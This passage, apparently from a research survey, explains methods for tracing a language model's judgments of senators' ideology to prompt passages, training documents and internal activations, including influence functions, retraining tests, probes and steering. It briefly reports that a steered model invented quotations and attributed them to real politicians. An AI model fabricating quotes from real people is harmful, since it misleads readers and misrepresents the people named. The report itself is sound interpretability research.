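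Chuang and colleagues use both tests to train a model to cite better. Their reward adds the two, and the probability under the full prompt cancels out. The reward therefore equals the log-probability of the answer given only the cited passages, minus its log-probability given everything else. In the example, citing A alone would give a reward of zero, since the answer is equally probable with only A and with only B. Citing both articles would give a positive reward. The reward is therefore higher for citing every copy of a fact, even though a reader could check the fact with one.

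### Cheaper scores

Thirty-two runs for one answer are feasible, but a study like the one on senators, with 5,151 comparisons and documents attached to each, would need about 165,000 runs. Two other methods reduce the computation in different ways.

AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does the heavy computation in advance. A language model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. In one example, the prompt was a report on an American football game and the question was about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gave high weights to the three field-goal distances that appear in the answer, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn one coefficient per head. To score a passage, AT2 multiplies the attention the passage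 receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adds the results.

They learn the coefficients from deletions, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model (32 random deletions for each of 2,000 training examples). The same coefficients then work for any new prompt, and scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run. Learning the coefficients and scoring 5,151 comparisons would together take the equivalent of fewer than 67,000 runs.

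On two models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters, AT2 was about as accurate as regressions that use many deletions for each answer, even on the model where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The paper also applies AT2 to a model that writes out its reasoning, to find which written steps the final answer depended on. AT2 needs access to the attention weights, so it cannot be used on closed models. Because it learns to predict the effects of random deletions with a linear formula, it has the same difficulty with interchangeable passages as the regression it replaces.

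*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different quantity, the leave-one-out weight of each passage, which is 0.1 for each article in the worked example. Computing it directly takes one run per passage, so longer prompts require more computation.

Their method replaces deletion with a dial for each passage, which runs from 0 (keep) to 1 (delete). As the dial increases, every attention head gives the passage proportionally less influence. The model's output then varies smoothly with the dials, so it can be expanded as a Taylor series around the full prompt, with linear terms, quadratic terms (squares and products of two dials), cubic terms, and so on. A standard gradient calculation gives the linear terms for all passages at once. For the later terms, the algorithm changes the dials together in random directions and computes how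 the gradient responds. Each run gives some information about every passage, and averaging over several runs separates their effects.

This works if the later parts of the series shrink quickly, an assumption that Liaw and colleagues call stability. Under it, the number of runs depends only on the error $\varepsilon$ that one is willing to accept, and grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

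Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many runs, but doubling the length of the prompt doesn't require any more. The researchers also prove that no method can do substantially better if it gets only the same kind of information from the model. For a short prompt, deleting each passage in turn still takes less computation, especially since each run with derivatives takes more than an ordinary one.

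So far this is mainly a theoretical result. Liaw and colleagues tried the new method on Llama-3.2-1B with twelve passages, one of which contained the answer to the question. They computed that passage's effect directly and used the new method only for the other eleven. The later parts of the series shrank over the four orders they computed, which is consistent with stability. However, Liaw and colleagues describe the experiments as "extremely minimal".

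| Method | What the score means | Runs for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting each passage in turn | Loss when one passage leaves the full prompt | One per passage |
| ContextCite | Average effect over random subsets | 32 to 256 |
| AT2 | Average effect over random subsets | Less than half of one, after about 64,000 in training |
| Sketching | Approximate loss when one passage leaves the full prompt | Depends on the error allowed, not on the length |

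A researcher using a faster method still has to decide which of these meanings they need. Even if both methods were perfectly accurate, the sketching method would give each of the two articles about Markey a value of 0.1, and ContextCite would give each 0.55.

### Knowledge the model already had

In the worked example, the model had no preference when both articles were missing. For a real senator, it would probably have one. Suppose the log-odds for Markey are 3.0 without any documents, which is a probability of 95%, and 3.1 with both articles. Each article then gets a very low score. The model may not have used the articles, or it may equally have learned the same facts in training and would otherwise have used them. The articles and the training are again two sources that can replace each other, but the researcher can't remove what the model learned in training by editing the prompt.

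Experiments by Kim and colleagues indicate how much stored knowledge can matter. GPT-4o answered 94% of a sample of trivia questions correctly without any evidence and 96% with evidence that contained the answer. When the researchers replaced every sentence of the evidence with a conflicting one, the model still answered 86% correctly. On school mathematics problems, where the evidence was a worked solution, it answered 24% correctly without the solution, 97% with it, and about 17% when the solution was wrong. The same model can therefore depend heavily on the supplied text for one kind of question and only a little for another.

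Any added text can disturb the model, which further complicates comparing answers with and without documents. GPT-3.5 answered 85% of the trivia questions correctly with no evidence, but only 70% when the prompt contained evidence that belonged to a different question. Evidence that contradicted the truth lowered accuracy by the same amount. The unrelated text hardly affected GPT-4o on these questions. A passage can thus change an answer without giving the model any evidence about it, and a deletion test would still count that change as weight. Replacing a document with an unrelated one of the same length, as well as deleting it, would help to separate the effect of its evidence from the effect of added text.

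When the entities are fictional, the model has few stored facts about them, but its parameters still determine how it uses the text. The prompts of Schuster and colleagues don't indicate that a civil registry is more reliable than a stranger on social media, so the preference for the registry must come from training. Likewise, if a prompt contains a senator's complete voting record, deleting votes one by one can show which of them changed the verdict. But the model learned from other texts to treat a vote for a climate bill as liberal.

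## Tracing an answer to training documents

Training data attribution scores each training document by its effect on an answer. A researcher could use it to look for the texts that led a model to treat a vote for a climate bill as liberal. Context attribution has a similar aim. Testing every training document directly, however, would take a separate training run for each one. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from a single trained model.

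### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation.

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on a document $z$, which is higher the less probable the network finds the text. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ documents. The derivation then has four steps:

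1. Give the document $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the best parameters become

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to $-1/n$ removes the document.

2. At a minimum, the gradient of this whole expression is zero. The gradient, written $\nabla L$, is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases.

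3. Differentiate this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$. The result shows how the parameters move as the document gains weight:

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around $\theta^*$.

4. Multiply this movement by the gradient of the loss on the query $z'$ (the prompt together with its answer), and by $-1/n$ for removal:

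$$\text{change in } L(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z', \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

In the formula, read from right to left, the document's gradient gives the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. The inverse Hessian shrinks that movement in directions that would sharply raise the average loss. The query's gradient then gives the effect of the movement on the answer's probability. A positive result means that the answer would be less probable without the document, so the document supported it.

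Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, its rating for Markey, and each of ten documents suggests a rating $x$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Training settles on the average, so if nine documents suggest 6 and one suggests 16, the rating is 7. The odd document has a gradient of 7 − 16 = −9, and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the document changes the rating by −9/10 = −0.9. The true change is −1. The two differ because the formula assumes the rating changes linearly as the document's weight falls to zero, which is a good approximation when one document is a small part of the training data.

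### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss of a large network is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. In a flat direction, inverting the Hessian means dividing by zero. The standard fix is to add a small constant to the curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removal.

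The effect of removing a document is also hard to measure. Two training runs on the same text produce slightly different models if the order of the documents or the random starting point differs. Removing one article among millions can easily change the model less than that.

The Hessian's size is another obstacle. For a network with 356 million parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian has about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ entries. That is too large to store, let alone invert, so every practical method approximates it.

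Some methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't need to assume that training reached a true minimum. They estimate how the final model would differ if one training step had skipped a document. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these estimates with the real effects, measured by retraining. They found that the usual formulas assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers nearly always use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum over from earlier steps.

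Accounting for the AdamW optimizer raised the rank correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test with GPT-2. For Llama 3.2-1B, the improvement depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move per step. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest of three learning rates, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps that follow an article, so articles processed early in a long training run are the hardest to score.

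### Influence on a comparison

A comparative prompt needs a score for the choice between two answers. Many documents make both answers more probable, simply because they teach the network political English or the names of senators. Sindlinger and colleagues use a contrast, which for a pair of senators would be

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, \text{Markey}) - I(z, \text{Booker})$$

where $I(z, \text{Markey})$ is the influence of document $z$ on the query that ends in "Markey".

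Suppose a long article about the Senate has an influence of 0.80 on "Markey" and 0.78 on "Booker", while a short note about the Green New Deal has an influence of 0.30 on "Markey" and −0.10 on "Booker". The article has more influence on the answer the model gave, but its contrast, the difference between its two scores, is only 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the note, so the note had much more effect on which of the two names the model chose.

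The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the difference between the two influences estimates how far the log-odds of Markey over Booker would fall without the document (apart from the constant $1/n$). The Bradley-Terry model turns log-odds into distances on a scale, so in principle one could trace the gap between two senators to documents in the same units.

### Retraining with and without the evidence

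For years, researchers judged influence scores mainly by looking at the highest-scoring documents. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that when Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, the top documents seemed to share surface features with the query more than its meaning. In 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that their method, TrackStar, was worse than keyword search at retrieving documents that state a queried fact. Laura Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

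These results may mean either that the scores are wrong or that the models depended on documents that don't state the fact. Reading the top-scoring documents isn't enough to tell which is true.

Sindlinger and colleagues therefore removed the evidence and trained again. They used GPT-2-type models with 125 or 356 million parameters and between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of training text. For each property they wanted to trace, they took three steps:

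1. Filter out every training sentence that carries the property, as far as an automatic filter can find them.
2. Train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text.
3. Take the questions that only the full model gets right, rank training sentences by the contrast, and count how many of the top ten belong to the filtered-out text.

Four of the properties were grammatical. For each, the model had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one.

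The researchers tested three approximations. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates curvature from how gradients vary across training texts and queries. K-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer and splits each layer's table into two much smaller ones. All three compress the gradients and scale them to the same length.

The table shows the results for the models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, where guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

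| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, filtered text | GradSim: top ten from filtered-out text | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
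| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four. Keyword search ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It got 100% on "himself" and about matched K-FAC on "Which girls ran?", but did worse on the other two.

For facts, the researchers used questions such as what the capital of Poland is, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for three wordings of the question. They trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and considered 3,221 facts whose two names occur together in at least ten sentences. For every fact the model had learned, they then removed all sentences that contain both names and many that contain only one, and trained again.

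Filtering out text that stated the facts reduced the share of learned facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model had learned 659 facts, and the filtered model still got 398 of them (60%) right. Some sentences may have escaped the filter because they used other spellings. The model may also have inferred answers from related facts, or guessed correctly because some answers are common.

The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to competition between answers. For example, once the filter has removed "Warsaw", the model can no longer give it instead of "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also processed their text in different orders, and the researchers trained each only once. Some of the 158 facts, and some of the 261 that only the full model got right, may therefore be accidents of training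 that can't be traced to a source document.

On those 261 facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. The best result for a model trained on a different corpus was 35%. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC, and keyword search did worse than both. That last comparison is unfair to keyword search, because contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels "Paris" and leaves only the two countries as search terms. When the researchers ranked by the correct answer alone, keyword search improved substantially.

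### What the top-ranked sentences contained

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the grammatical property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could indirectly support "the boy hurt himself". Most of the top-ranked sentences that had the property contained the exact word from the query. In the largest models, this share ranged from 79% to 99% across the four properties, so a query about "anymore" mostly returned sentences with "anymore" and only sometimes ones with "ever" or "yet".

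For facts, K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia had these features, which can overlap:

| Feature of the sentence | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
| Only one of the two names | 66% |
| Both names | 19% |
| A fragment without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." | 22% |
| The same relation, but for a different answer | 4–9% |
| The relation without any name, such as "capital of" | 2–13% |

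The fragments probably rank so high because every gradient is scaled to the same length. A name that makes up half of a four-word line then counts for far more than the same name in a long paragraph.

Sentences with only one of the names are far more common than sentences with both, and may teach the network which answers are likely in general. If the same holds for senators, the most influential documents for the answer "Markey" would include many that merely mention him. This would fit the experiments on rivers and stadiums, in which a model's choice depended partly on popularity. It would also make a list of influential documents a poor guide to the reasons for an answer.

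For most of these factual questions, ranking documents by the correct answer alone gave much the same result as ranking by the contrast between the two answers, because no text supported the wrong one. The senator question is different because thousands of articles are about Booker, and some describe him as liberal. The contrast should therefore matter more there, as it did for "himself" and "anymore", where ranking by one answer alone worked much worse.

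### Facts that many documents repeat

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how repetition affects influence scores. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from their documents, so they knew which documents each attribution method should find. They varied the number of differently worded documents for each fact from 1 to 50.

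TRAK, a well-known gradient method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one, and less than 10% when each had fifty. Under the same change, EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents in the same format as the test question but about an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. Keyword search worked well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

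They trace the problem to the way these methods combine the words of a document. Only a few words state the fact, and their scores disappear in an average over the whole text. The ordinary loss makes this worse. If the network gives a word the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{ordinary}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where $L_{\text{log-odds}}$ is the negative log-odds of the word. A word that the network predicts with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of this gradient, while a filler word with a probability of 20% keeps four fifths. After fifty documents about the same fact, the network may well predict the decisive word confidently in all of them.

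Yu and colleagues changed the simplest gradient method in two ways. They computed the gradients from the log-odds, and they averaged only the ten highest-scoring words of each document. In one setting with fifty documents per fact and added distractions, the original method found 1% of the right documents. One change alone raised this to 30% and the other to 35%, and both together raised it to 100%.

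Whether the original low scores were a mistake depends on the definition of weight. If fifty documents state the same fact, a leave-one-out weight near zero is correct for each of them. The benchmark tests whether a method can find those documents, so a method could do badly because it estimates a different quantity. However, with weights so close to zero, the ranking would also be mostly noise.

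The changed scores do help to predict the effect of removing many documents at once. On an older benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% with the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the fall from 30% to 46%.

### Tracing in reverse, and tracing concepts

Another way to trace an answer is to train the model on it and measure how the model's loss on each training document changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of a model. They train one copy to make a generated text more probable and the other to make it less probable, then compute each copy's loss on every training text. The texts whose loss differs most between the copies get the highest scores.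 The method relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly symmetrical, meaning that if training on a document affected the answer, training on the answer will also affect the model's loss on that document.

A test of the hypothesis used a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literature and covered only four generated texts. Retraining without the score's top 20, 50 or 100 passages made the generated text less probable than retraining without the passages that keyword search or TrackStar ranked highest. The score uses the absolute size of the change, so it can't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely. To learn why a model chose Markey over Booker, a researcher would have to keep the sign of the change.

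All these methods start from one text, and its wording affects which documents rank highest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept instead. It takes a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as giving "evil" answers, and replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the activation along that direction. The rest of the formula stays the same.

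They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with four fine-tuning datasets, including one in which half the examples gave bad medical advice. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential, trained again, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Concept influence did best on all four datasets. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was often about as good as ordinary influence functions. It took 57 seconds to process 1,000 examples, while influence functions took about 1,160 seconds.

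With a direction for "liberal", researchers could use the same method to look for the texts that shaped the model's concept of liberalism. The result would depend less on the wording used for any one pair of senators. But if the model compares two senators without using that concept, a text can shape the concept without affecting the answer.

### From documents to "news" and "voting records"

Political scientists usually want to know how much a model's scale depends on news coverage and how much on voting records, rather than how much it depends on one article. The obvious way to measure this is to label every document by type and add up the contrasts within each type.

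Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that adding up the scores of individual documents does not give the effect of the group. This happens even in the one-parameter model, which meets every assumption of the derivation. Suppose five news profiles suggest a rating of 10 for Markey and five voting reports suggest 4, so the model's rating is 7. Removing all five profiles lowers the rating by 3, but the influence function gives each profile −0.3, for a total of −1.5, half the real effect. Even the exact effects of removing one profile at a time total only about −1.67.

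In this example, removing a profile gives each remaining document a larger share of the average. Real documents interact in more ways. If a hundred newspapers carry the same report, even the sum of their leave-one-out weights can be near zero, although removing all hundred copies might change the answer.

Totals can also hide disagreement. If half of the news articles favour Markey and half favour Booker, the sum for "news" is close to zero even if the model depends heavily on news. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately is better. The scaling used by Sindlinger and colleagues also makes totals hard to interpret. It discards the size of each gradient, so the scores can rank sentences, but their sum is not an amount of log-odds.

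Matlin and colleagues describe a study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic output to its training text. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. The document scores reflected toxic passages, but also common function words and a few unusual tokens in harmless text. When the researchers targeted short passages instead, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

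Direct testing is more reliable for a few large classes of documents than for single documents, because the number of training runs becomes manageable. Five classes, such as news, voting records, encyclopedias, social media and everything else, have only 32 possible combinations. Training one small model on each combination would give the exact Shapley value of every class for those runs, along with the interactions between classes. The experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues took 1,730 hours of GPU time in total, so a university group could run this test, though repeating every run to average out chance would multiply the GPU time.

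Such an experiment raises three difficulties:

- Small models may not know enough. The Wikipedia model had learned only 13.4% of the full set of 7,731 facts, and few of its opinions about senators would be worth explaining.
- Someone has to decide what replaces the missing text. Training without news on less text answers a different question from training on the same amount with more of everything else.
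- The classes overlap. Newspapers report votes, so removing official voting records leaves much of their content in place, while removing every mention of a vote also removes a good part of the news.

The overlap complicates removal tests as well as labelling. If removing voting records from the training data doesn't change the model's answer, the answer may still depend on votes, because the model could have learned about them from newspapers.

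### How training could teach trust in a source

Training a model to predict text could give it the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues measured, without anyone intending it. If other documents repeat most of what official registers state, but repeat claims from anonymous posts less often, a model that learns more from registers will predict those other documents better.

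Influence scores estimate how a model's answer would change if a training document were removed, and they would miss much of why the model gives a document weight. Suppose a register reports how Markey voted, and the model has learned from thousands of unrelated documents to favour registers. The report's score measures only what the report adds once the model has that preference. Each of the unrelated documents has a tiny effect on the answer about Markey, and none mentions him, so neither the report's score nor a list of the ten most influential documents would show that the report's weight depends on them.

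Researchers can use invented sources to test whether a model learns to trust one source more than another. They first train the model on many claims from two made-up registers, along with other texts that usually confirm one register and contradict the other. They then train it on new claims from each register that no other text confirms, and ask about those claims without naming a source. If the model repeats the reliable register's new claims more often, it has learned to give that register's claims more weight. Swapping the registers' names in a second run would rule out a preference for one of the names.

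### Closed models and closed data

Every gradient method requires access to the model's parameters, and tracing an answer to its real sources also requires access to the training text. Political scientists often use models for which one or both are unavailable.

Llama 3.3, which Wu used for the federal agencies, has public parameters but no public training data. A researcher can still compute the influence score of any document she has, such as an article from a newspaper's archive. The score estimates how the answer would shift if the document had a little more weight in training. It doesn't show whether the document was in the training data. She also has to estimate the Hessian from other text, because she doesn't have the training data.

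Outsiders can't compute gradients for GPT-3.5. They can search public web archives for a suspected source, as Di Leo and colleagues did, or rule out texts that appeared after the training cutoff. Finding a text in an archive shows only that the model may have seen it.

The remaining option is to repeat the comparisons with a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, and trace its answers instead. The results then apply only to that model, even if GPT-3.5 gives the same answers.

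The amount of training text is a problem for open models too. Sindlinger and colleagues scored about 5 million of the 146 million sentences in their largest general corpus, and Olmo 3's training text is roughly a thousand times as large as that corpus. A researcher would have to narrow the candidates first, most likely by searching for the senators' names. That search would find articles about Markey and Booker but miss the texts from which the model learned what "liberal" means.

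## Reading the compared quantity from the network's activations

A researcher who runs an open model herself can record its activations, even if she has none of its training text. If the network computes a number for how liberal Markey is before it answers, she could read that number directly instead of collecting thousands of the model's verdicts. Several studies have found something like such a number in fairly small open models.

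### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a simple predictor that takes a model's activations as input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues, who ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B and recorded the activations partway through the network. They trained a classifier on these activations to tell true statements from false ones, and it classified 94% of new statements correctly.

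For a quantity such as ideology, the predictor can be a linear regression:

1. Give the model one prompt per lawmaker, and record the activations at one place in the network as a list of numbers, $x_i$.
2. Look up a known score $y_i$ for each lawmaker.
3. Find the weights $\theta$ that predict the scores best, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

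4. Test the predictions on lawmakers left out of the fitting.

Here $\theta \cdot x$ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the list has only two numbers, the weights are (0.4, −0.2), and Markey's activations are (−1.0, 0.5). His reading is then −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5, on a scale where negative numbers are liberal. The weights define the direction in the space of activations along which the reading rises fastest.

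A good prediction shows that the activations contain information about the score, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding twice the weights to Markey's activations gives (−0.2, 0.1) and a reading of −0.1. If the text also becomes more conservative, the direction affects what the model writes.

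### Vote scores in three chat models

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They used all 552 members of the 2019–2021 Congress, including the president, and their scores from DW-NOMINATE, the vote-based scale. They prompted the models for a statement by each politician, and the reply began "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The prompt did not include the politician's party or state, unlike the one in the senator study.

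Each model has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, and the researchers trained a separate probe on each head's output, for a total of 1,024 probes per model. They fitted the probes on half the lawmakers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The best probes were mostly on heads in the middle layers. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 probes improved the results slightly.

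| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head, rank correlation with votes | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best 32 heads, averaged | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Same heads applied to news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength and slant of the text | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

More flexible predictors did no better overall, so a linear direction seems to capture most of the information these heads contain about the scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes could not simply fit any set of labels.

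The third row shows a test of whether the probes had learned only a list of names and scores. Kim and colleagues had the models begin writing reports as if for 400 news outlets, such as Fox News, and applied the old probes without retraining. The readings agreed fairly well with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels judge articles. The probes could not have relied on memorised vote scores, because news outlets have no voting records in Congress.

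The probes transferred less well to 411 political parties around the world, where the correlation was 0.531 for Llama-2. It was 0.920 in New Zealand and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some countries. These country figures are rough because most countries have only a handful of parties in the data. The labels may also explain part of the weaker correlation. They are based on party manifestos, and Di Leo and colleagues found that they can depend heavily on the scoring formula.

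For the steering test, the researchers had the models write 1,134 short statements about nine issues, including abortion and gun control, while adding the probes' directions at different strengths. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each statement was, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample of 21 statements. In all three models, a stronger conservative push produced more conservative text. Llama-2, which supported same-sex marriage without the push, wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman when pushed in the conservative direction.

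Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama-2's training text ended. One was a law supporting nuclear energy, which the prompt described in neutral terms. The model supported the law either way, but it wrote about marginalised communities when steered in a liberal direction and about reliance on Russia and China when steered in a conservative one. Steering therefore does more than retrieve stored opinions about known events. At strengths beyond those used in the main test, however, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent.

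### Party or ideology

A probe could reach a high correlation with votes by detecting little more than a lawmaker's party. If the two parties were equally large and every Democrat voted to the left of every Republican, which is close to the truth in a recent Congress, a scale with one value per party would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the votes. No single head in the table has a higher correlation.

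This comparison is a little unfair to the probes. They give every lawmaker a different reading, so they can get the order within a party wrong, whereas a scale with two values doesn't try. If a probe separates the parties perfectly, its overall rank correlation is

$$\rho = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\, r$$

where $r$ is the average rank correlation within the parties. Random order within each party would give 0.75. The best single heads therefore imply a correlation of about 0.4 within the parties, and the averages of 32 heads imply about 0.5. This is only a rough calculation, because a probe may also put some lawmakers on the wrong side.

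The probes probably distinguish between members of the same party, but much less well than the headline figures suggest. In the senator study, the correlations within the parties were 0.838 and 0.649, but that study used ChatGPT-3.5, a much larger model, and senators are better known than most members of the House. Anyone using a probe to compare Markey with Booker should compute its accuracy within each party separately, or fit it to one party alone.

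The direction could represent how closely the model associates a name with Republicans or Democrats, rather than ideology. It isn't simply a record of party membership, because news outlets don't belong to parties, but the model could associate Fox News with a party just as it could a senator. Ideology and party association differ most for politicians who break with their own side, and there are too few of them to affect a correlation over 552 people much.

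### A partisan direction in tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at every layer to predict whether each tweet's author was a Republican or a Democrat. She trained the probes on the full list of 4,096 numbers that each layer passes on to the next, rather than on the output of single heads.

Tam measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen Democratic one. The AUC was barely above chance in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and was 0.935 at layer 18 on tweets left out of the fitting. When she asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right for only 64.4% of the tweets.

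Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. The gap is smaller than the two numbers suggest, because an AUC isn't a percentage of correct answers. The average readings for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the readings follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. That is still well above the model's 64.4%, but the probe was trained on a very large number of labelled tweets. It could learn slogans or topics that happened to separate the parties in those years, while the model had to answer without any examples. Tam also points out that many tweets have no partisan content, which lowers the model's accuracy. But such tweets should also lower the AUC, so they can't explain much of the gap.

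Tam then steered the model at layer 18 while it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. A push to the left made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage. A push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", in a quotation that the model appears to have made up and attributed to a real Republican congressman. Steering also affected answers to some nonpolitical questions. Asked where to move, the model recommended Portland and Seattle after a push to the left and Omaha and Tulsa after a push to the right. Its advice on cars was neutral in both cases.

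The pushes did not always shift the text in the expected direction. The leftward push produced an invented warning from Barack Obama about enlarging the Supreme Court, which is mainly a Democratic proposal, while the rightward push produced a partial defence of the idea. Tam also tried removing the partisan component from the activations. The model then described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but its completion about Medicare for All still sounded conservative. She suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what she removed.

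### Four directions instead of one

A single direction assumes that left and right mean the same thing on every issue. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided politics into four dimensions and looked for a direction for each. They took 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write statements about each event from the left and the right of a dimension, about 10,000 statements in all. They then ran the statements through eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama3-8B, linear probes classified new statements from the same collection with the following accuracy at the best layer:

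| Dimension | Left and right ends | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality, market | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe, nation | 99.1% |
| Civil | Liberty, authority | 91.6% |
| Society | Progress, tradition | 96.5% |

These figures may overstate how well the probes work. GPT-4o wrote the statements to fit lists of terms such as "wealth redistribution" and "deregulation", so a probe could do well by detecting those terms. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested statements from an online political quiz and a website about media bias. The four separate probes stayed accurate on these, while a probe trained on a single left–right dimension did worse.

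They also compared the directions with each other. In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a similarity of 0.85 to the direction for civil authority, a right-wing idea in their scheme. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. The researchers take this to mean that the model mixes the two ideas in its early layers and separates them later.

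The first of these numbers may be unreliable because it comes from a method that finds the direction along which pairs of left and right statements differ most. That difference need not be political, and the method was the least accurate of the three tested. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about giving each senator a single score. Two senators may differ in opposite ways on economic policy and civil liberties, and a single direction would combine these differences in proportions that depend on the training labels and the layer.

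### When the reading changes but the answer doesn't

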